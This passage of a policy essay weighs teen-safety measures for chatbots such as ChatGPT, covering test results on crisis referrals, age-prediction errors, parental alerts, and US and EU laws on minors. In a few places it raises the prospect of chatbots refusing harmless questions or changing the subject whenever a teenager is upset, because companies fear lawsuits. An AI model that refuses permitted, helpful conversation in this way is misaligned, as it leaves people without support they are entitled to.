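The bigger gap is between a chatbot's reply and its effect on the teenager. A tester can record that ChatGPT named a hotline, but not whether a frightened 14-year-old would have called it. She might ignore the number, and a kind, sensible answer that scored badly might help her. So there is still no real figure to use in the accounting rule for how much these protections reduce harm, and a 74% referral rate cannot be used as that figure.

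The institute takes money from philanthropy and industry, including companies whose products it rates, though it claims full editorial independence in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. According to ABC News, OpenAI is one of Common Sense Media's funders. The institute still gave ChatGPT its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk", and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it, which suggests the funding did not make it lenient. Money from OpenAI's competitors could bias it against OpenAI. The institute published its method and figures, so readers can check its conclusions to some extent whatever its motives.

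### Gemini, Meta AI and Claude

Results for other chatbots are older and less detailed. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teenage accounts and protections where these existed. All four companies had improved how their chatbots handled explicit talk of suicide. But Common Sense Media found that the chatbots missed warning signs of other conditions, including anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis, and rated them unacceptable for teenagers seeking mental health support.

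Those results suggest that chatbots from companies other than OpenAI have the same weakness. They do not show how the four chatbots compare at the end of 2026, because the companies have changed their products since the tests. There appears to be no newer test of all four on the same prompts, and none of the companies appears to have published a count of missed alerts.

Anthropic does not allow people under 18 to use Claude. This ban removes the need for a teenage version only if the company can identify the teenagers who break it, and to do that it must judge users' ages, as it would to offer a teenage version.

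### Guessing who is a teenager

ChatGPT's age prediction uses signals such as how long an account has existed, the times of day someone uses it and the general topics they discuss. The prediction matters most for teenagers who claim to be adults. The institute's testers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds to send about 1,000 prompts over seven days on subjects such as middle school and puberty. They also wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies but did not move any of the accounts to the teenage version.

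OpenAI told Fried that the system needs several signals and can take up to two weeks. It said users get some extra protection in the meantime, though less than in ChatGPT for Teens. The test stopped halfway through that two-week period. Refusing to rely on a stated age makes some sense, because an adult may be writing a story in a child's voice. But two weeks is a long time for a 13-year-old in trouble, and a parent who sees ChatGPT mention her daughter's age could reasonably assume that the protections are on.

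In March 2026 The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that ChatGPT's age-prediction system had mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. If that rate applied to all of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18, about 12 million would not get the protections for teenagers. The true number could be lower, since many teenagers give their real age, so the system does not have to estimate it.

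The share of teenagers protected then depends on how many lie about their age and how many of those the system catches. Suppose a third of ChatGPT's teenagers registered as adults, in line with Ofcom's figure for British children who have faked their age online. The protections would reach 83% of all teenagers on ChatGPT if age prediction found half of those who lied (0.67 + 0.33 × 0.50), and 67% if it found none. Either figure is far higher than any likely uptake of linked accounts.

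Catching more teenagers means restricting more adults who are mistaken for them. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, so perhaps 900 million are adults, and wrongly flagging 2% of them would put 18 million adults in the teenage version. To leave it, they have to give a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck there who saw this as an invasion of privacy. Persona deletes the selfies and documents within seven days and does not pass them to OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, but an adult who asks a chatbot private questions may still object.

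Mistakes about age can also remove protections that a family has already set up. When the system decides that a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's has turned 18, it ends the parental controls and turns off the teenage protections. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that the parent is notified but cannot correct an error, because only the teenager can verify the account's age. A 15-year-old mistakenly given an adult account has little reason to do so.

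Even with a user's correct age, ChatGPT does not yet adjust much for age differences among teenagers. The institute found no meaningful difference between what it gave a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. ChatGPT for Teens applies one set of limits from ages 13 to 17, whereas graduated driving licences ease restrictions in stages.

### Laxer apps and false confidence

A teenager who finds ChatGPT too strict can switch to another chatbot. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) reported that Character.AI, Nomi and Replika posed unacceptable risks to anyone under 18. CBS News reported that in the same year the group considered ChatGPT a "moderate risk" and safer than chatbots built to play characters or romantic partners. ChatGPT now has the lowest rating, as the companion apps did then, although the tests have also become more extensive.

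Nobody seems to have measured how many teenagers switch to a laxer app when a chatbot becomes stricter, though the number could determine whether a protection reduces harm overall. As an invented example, suppose that ChatGPT's protections cut harm per hour by 30%, and that a laxer app does twice as much harm per hour as an unprotected ChatGPT. The protections would then increase total harm if teenagers moved more than about 23% of their chatting to the laxer app (0.77 × 0.70 + 0.23 × 2 ≈ 1.0). The institute's proposal to keep teenagers off ChatGPT altogether has the same problem, because it would give all of them a reason to look elsewhere.

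This also favors protections that teenagers barely notice. Offering the girl a hotline number or asking whether she is safe takes nothing away from her, so it gives her no reason to leave, whereas refusing to discuss her friend might give her one.

Protections that sound stronger than they are can also mislead parents. Before the tests, Torney and Radesky warned in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that alerts that are too slow or too rare could give families a false sense of safety. A mother who has linked her account to her daughter's may take a lack of alerts to mean that her daughter is fine, and stop asking how she is. OpenAI does tell parents that alerts may miss some concerns and are not real-time monitoring, but only on a help page they have to read.

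Tom Siegel, who heads the institute, told Fried that parents should talk seriously with their teenagers about AI and find them other sources of support. This advice is sensible while the alerts remain unproven, but it returns part of the work to families, including those with the least time for it. Researchers could also find out whether parents relax after linking accounts by asking them and their teenagers how often they talk, once before linking and again a few months later.

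## Whom should the law make responsible?

Every law on children and chatbots relies on someone to act. It can require parental permission, bar minors from using chatbots, make companies design safer products, or make someone teach people about AI. Many laws combine these approaches, but each is easier to judge separately, by asking what happens if whoever is supposed to act does nothing.

In the United States, the states have acted faster than Congress. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 state chatbot laws that governors had signed by August 2026. By November, their organisation, the Future of Privacy Forum, had counted about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. According to *It's Time for Accountability* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), no federal law specifically required chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it as of 30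 November. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will lapse.

### Parental permission

In April 2026 Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) with two other senators. That version would let a child under 13 use a chatbot only through a family account that a parent controls. A teenager could have an ordinary account only after a parent gave consent the company could verify.

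The parent of a teenager could also set up a family account. This would let the parent limit the teenager's time, turn off notifications and purchases, decide how long the chatbot remembers what the teenager tells it, and read a full record of the teenager's conversations with it.

Cruz presents the bill as putting parents in charge, but it relies on them less than that suggests. If a parent consents and does nothing more, the company must lock the teenager's settings at the most protective level. Most V-chip owners never touched the menus, and parents who did the same here would leave their teenagers with the strictest settings instead of none. (The bill does not say what the strictest time limit is. Taken literally, it could be zero minutes.)

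The bill depends on parents most at the consent stage. A teenager whose parent never answers the request would get no account, and companies would have to close teenagers' existing accounts that lack a parent's consent.

The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved an amended version in the summer. Cruz's remarks in the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* show that it gives companies more duties. They would have to make reasonable efforts to keep chatbots from showing minors obscene material or encouraging suicidal thoughts. They would also have to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and, only if the minor is connected to a family account, notify the parents.

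These duties apply only if the company knows the user is a minor. The bill does not require age checks, but it treats a company as knowing what it should have inferred from the circumstances. Testers who told ChatGPT they were 13 stayed on adult accounts for a week, and under this bill OpenAI might struggle to argue that it did not know.

The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report how many parents adopt family accounts and how well each control works. The adoption figure is badly needed, but it might not come out until three years after the bill became law, because the rules would take effect after one year and the office would then have two more years to report.

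*The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) sets out the objections to the bill from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. Some parents supervise closely and others set a few general rules, but every company would have to build the same monitoring system, whether the child is 8 or 17. The stored conversations would attract hackers and could end up in lawsuits or family disputes. EFF also expects companies to demand proof of age, whatever the bill says, because they would fear penalties for misjudging a user's age.

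EFF overstates its case when it calls the record permanent, because the bill does not say how long companies must keep it. The privacy risk is still real, because a company can't show a parent two months of chats without storing them. EFF would prefer that regulators use existing laws against deceptive products while the Federal Trade Commission finishes its inquiry into chatbots and children. Until then, families would have only the protections that companies choose to offer.

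### Keeping minors out

The GUARD Act would give parents no say in whether their children use AI companions. The version now before the U.S. Congress would forbid companies to let anyone under 18 use one. Users would have to prove they were adults, for example with an identity document, and typing in a birth date would not be enough. A company could pay up to $250,000 for each violation. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office.

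How much this would change depends on what counts as a companion. The definition covers chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. They must also show lasting affection, respond to a user's emotional disclosures, or present themselves as a persistent character. Character.AI fits easily, but it is less clear whether ChatGPT does. If the 14-year-old tells ChatGPT about her friend every night and it replies with sympathy, a court might decide it is a companion.

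A cautious company could respond by requiring proof of age from everyone, or by training its chatbot to change the subject whenever a teenager is upset. Changing the subject might comply with the law and still be bad for the teenager.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objects in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) that companions can also help minors as tutors, coaches or therapists. Supporters of the ban can reply that nobody has shown how to make a companion safe for a lonely teenager, and that a ban does not depend on parents paying attention. But the ban could push teenagers to services that ignore American law.

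### Duties on companies

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, makes chatbot companies responsible for safety measures. They must have a procedure for detecting and responding to talk of suicide or self-harm. They must also tell minors that the chatbot is an AI, remind them of this and suggest breaks, and keep it from producing sexually explicit material for them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). TechInformed's *California passes SB 243, first child safety rules for AI chatbots* reports that the reminders come every three hours and that users who can show that a violation injured them may sue.

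These rules apply even if parents do nothing. But SB 243 sets no success rate, so a company can comply with a procedure that often fails. ChatGPT's missed crisis referrals in the 2026 tests therefore do not show that OpenAI broke the law. The reminders are probably the weakest part, since nearly everyone who talks to a chatbot already knows it is an AI.

Child safety advocates had wanted a stronger California bill, AB 1064, which Governor Gavin Newsom did not sign, according to LAist's *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids' mental health*. In September 2026 Newsom signed further laws on children and the internet. These include limits on chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026).

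Some other states try to address dependence more directly. Washington requires companies to take reasonable measures against prolonged emotional relationships between companion chatbots and minors, but exempts educational tools, according to K-12 Dive. The U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) would ban advertising to minors in chatbots and limit how long chatbots remember what minors tell them. The Commerce Committee has approved that bill too.

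Many state laws also require companies to offer parental tools. Inside Privacy's *State and Federal Developments in Minors’ Privacy in 2026* (2026) reports that Georgia, Connecticut and Colorado require them for all users under 18. Idaho, Nebraska and Iowa require them for children under 13, and for older minors where the risks justify it. Unless the tools are on by default, parents still have to find them, as they did under the V-chip law.

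Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, wants Congress to impose a duty of care. Companies would have to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, test whether their chatbots are safe for minors, and publish the results. The group argues that companies can quietly drop voluntary promises, and that large AI companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. It also thinks OpenAI could probably have caught the missing crisis referrals before launch if the law had required such tests.

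A duty of care can cover harms that lawmakers haven't thought of yet, which matters when a company can change its chatbot overnight. But the duty is to take "reasonable" care, and that word is vague. A company that fears a lawsuit may make its chatbot refuse to discuss anything sad with a 15-year-old, and nobody can easily sue because a chatbot failed to comfort them. Published tests would help, especially if they also measured how often the chatbot refused harmless questions.

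The House and Senate are already divided over a similar duty of care for social media companies, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). A group can support both a duty of care and parental permission. Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, also backs the CHATBOT Act, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*.

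### Does a warning excuse an unsafe design?

American courts have long dealt with manufacturers who say they warned people. Many courts follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of the law. Its general rule is that a warning does not excuse a dangerous design if the manufacturer could reasonably have made the product safer and the warning leaves much of the risk. The previous edition, from the 1960s, had let sellers assume that people would read and obey warnings.

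In a Texas case from 1998, a man was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a slightly larger wheel when the tyre exploded and injured him. The tyre had a prominent label warning against fitting it to a wheel of that size. The Texas Supreme Court still upheld the finding that the tyre was defective, because there was evidence that a safer design was available.

By the same reasoning, a notice that a chatbot is not a therapist would not excuse a company that could reasonably have stopped the chatbot from encouraging dependence. The family would still have to show that a safer design was reasonable and would have prevented or reduced the harm. That is much harder to show for two months of sympathetic replies, each harmless on its own, than for an exploding tyre.

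It is also unsettled whether a chatbot is a product in this sense. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's design claims against Character.AI to go ahead, but the company agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. A model bill from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) would declare that chatbots are products.

The European Union's AI Act puts a similar preference into a rule that applies before anyone is hurt. Under Article 9(5), companies must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. They must then add controls for the risks that remain, and also provide information and, where appropriate, training. Engineers follow nearly the same order for machines.

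But Article 9(5) covers only high-risk AI systems. These include systems that decide who gets into a school, grade pupils or watch for cheating in exams. They also include some products, such as toys, if EU law requires an outside body to assess them. A general chatbot isn't high-risk just because teenagers confide in it. Under the 2024 text, a talking teddy bear might therefore have to meet the rule even though an app running the same model does not.

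The information and training are also for "deployers", the organisations and people who use the system professionally, so neither would reach a parent at home. Another part of the Act does cover ordinary chatbots. It bans AI that exploits people's age-related vulnerabilities in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

### A duty to teach

Article 4 of the AI Act, which took effect in February 2025, is a rare example of a legal duty to teach people about AI. In its original form, it requires organisations that provide or professionally use AI systems to do their best to make sure that their staff, and others who operate the systems for them, know enough about AI. It may require a school to train its teachers, but it does not require OpenAI to teach the 14-year-old or her parents.

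The duty may already be weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that governments and the Commission should merely encourage companies to provide this training. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would also postpone the rules on high-risk systems, in some cases until 2028. EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the package in May 2026, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). It is unclear how much of the original duty survived.

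ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) recommends teaching families digital literacy, making parental controls easy to find, and adding a "child flag" to devices. It opposes bans, time limits set by law, and age checks for every user. Ambrose argues that parents can fit the rules to a child better than a legislature can, because families want different things and their children have different needs. However, ITIF also wants policymakers to address chatbots' conversations with suicidal children, rather than leaving everything to parents.

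The flag would remove some of the work that makes parental controls unpopular. A parent would switch it on once, when setting up a phone, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for it and block that content. But a parent would still have to choose to switch it on, so it would leave out many of the children whom other controls miss.

Colorado has chosen a stronger version of this idea. From July 2028, companies that make operating systems must ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account and pass an age signal to apps. Parents won't need to know about the feature, although a teenager who sets up her own phone can still lie about her age.

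Funding may influence some of these positions. ITIF has received money from large technology companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, which would probably find parental controls cheaper than bans or lawsuits. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation, also helps lead Public First Action, a political group to which Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026. Anthropic already bars users under 18, so strict rules on minors might cost it less than they cost its competitors. EFF relies largely on individual donors.

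### What about the child's own rights?

The American debate is mostly about whether parents or companies should control what children do. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child starts from the child's rights in its General Comment No. 25 (2021) on the digital environment. It says governments should hold companies to high standards of safety and privacy, and parents' monitoring should be proportionate and suit the child's growing maturity.

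On this view, the CHATBOT Act's strict default settings are easier to defend than its full record of conversations, at least when the user is 17. The GUARD Act would protect teenagers from manipulation but ignore what they value in AI companions.

The Committee also says that children should not need a parent's consent to use online counselling or prevention services. Some teenagers use chatbots for counselling, although chatbots are not counselling services. If the 14-year-old is afraid of her father, a law that requires his permission could keep her from one of the few places where she might see a crisis number. The United States has never ratified the convention that the Committee interprets, so the Committee's guidance does not bind Congress.

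### A mother with no time to spare

Suppose a mother works two jobs and reads little English. Her 15-year-old son uses a chatbot most evenings, on an account not linked to hers. The table shows what she would have to do under each approach.

| Approach | What the mother must do | What her son gets if she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Parental permission (CHATBOT Act) | Answer a request for consent | No account |
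| Exclusion (GUARD Act) | Nothing | No companion, but perhaps other chatbots |
| Duties on companies (SB 243, duty of care) | Nothing | The company's protections, as far as they work |
| Child flag (ITIF) | Switch it on | No protection from the flag |
| Teaching parents | Find the advice, understand it and use it | No protection |

The CHATBOT Act would serve this family quite well if the mother agrees to the company's request. Her son would get locked settings and, under the amended version, a referral to a crisis service if he became suicidal, though she would not be alerted. But the bill as introduced does not require companies to send the request in a language she reads. Her son might translate it, and he has a stake in her answer. If she ignores the request, he may open another account claiming to be 19 and lose the protections for minors.

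The GUARD Act places no duty on the boy's mother, but it leaves a gap in homes where people share devices. It lets companies confirm that a user is an adult by checking the age on the device's operating-system account, among other methods. If the boy borrows his mother's tablet, the company may take him for an adult.

Duties on companies suit this family best if the protections work. When they fail, the family has to do some of the work itself. The right to sue under SB 243 is much less useful to someone who has no lawyer and cannot easily read the chat log. Enforcement by a state's attorney general does not depend on the family in the same way. Published safety tests would also help, because journalists and child safety groups could read them even if the family never does.

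Teaching could still reach her son through his school without asking anything of her. Article 4 would not require those lessons.

### A family that wants more freedom

Other parents use chatbots every day and have talked about them with their 16-year-old daughter for years. They are happy for her to practise Spanish each evening with a chatbot that plays a fictional character and remembers her earlier conversations with it.

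The GUARD Act would probably forbid this until she turns 18, because a persistent character that simulates a relationship fits its definition of a companion. Her parents could not allow it, even after careful thought.

Under the CHATBOT Act, her parents could loosen her settings only by opening a family account, which would also give them access to everything she writes. They could promise not to look, but she would have to trust them. EFF's complaint about a single model of parenting is most convincing here. Lawmakers could address much of it by letting parents change the settings without getting access to the conversations.

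ITIF's approach suits this family well because it leaves nearly every decision to them. It assumes that parents have the time and knowledge the first mother lacks.

If the law makes companies responsible for protecting minors, the effect depends on whether parents can waive the protections. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* lists two South Carolina bills that would have protected minors from manipulative features unless a parent consented. Both failed in 2026. A waiver makes sense for memory or long sessions, which can be useful, but no parent has a good reason to let a chatbot encourage self-harm.

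Waivers may reduce protection only slightly if few families use them. In the earlier invented example, the default removed 27% of all harm. If parents waived it for one in 20 of the accounts it covers, it would still remove about 26% (0.27 × 0.95).

The loss would be larger if the teenagers at greatest risk asked most persistently for a waiver. If a fifth of the harm occurred on accounts with waivers, the default would reduce total harm by only about 22% (0.27 × 0.80). Companies might also keep asking parents until they agreed, so a law that allows waivers would need to limit how often a company may ask.
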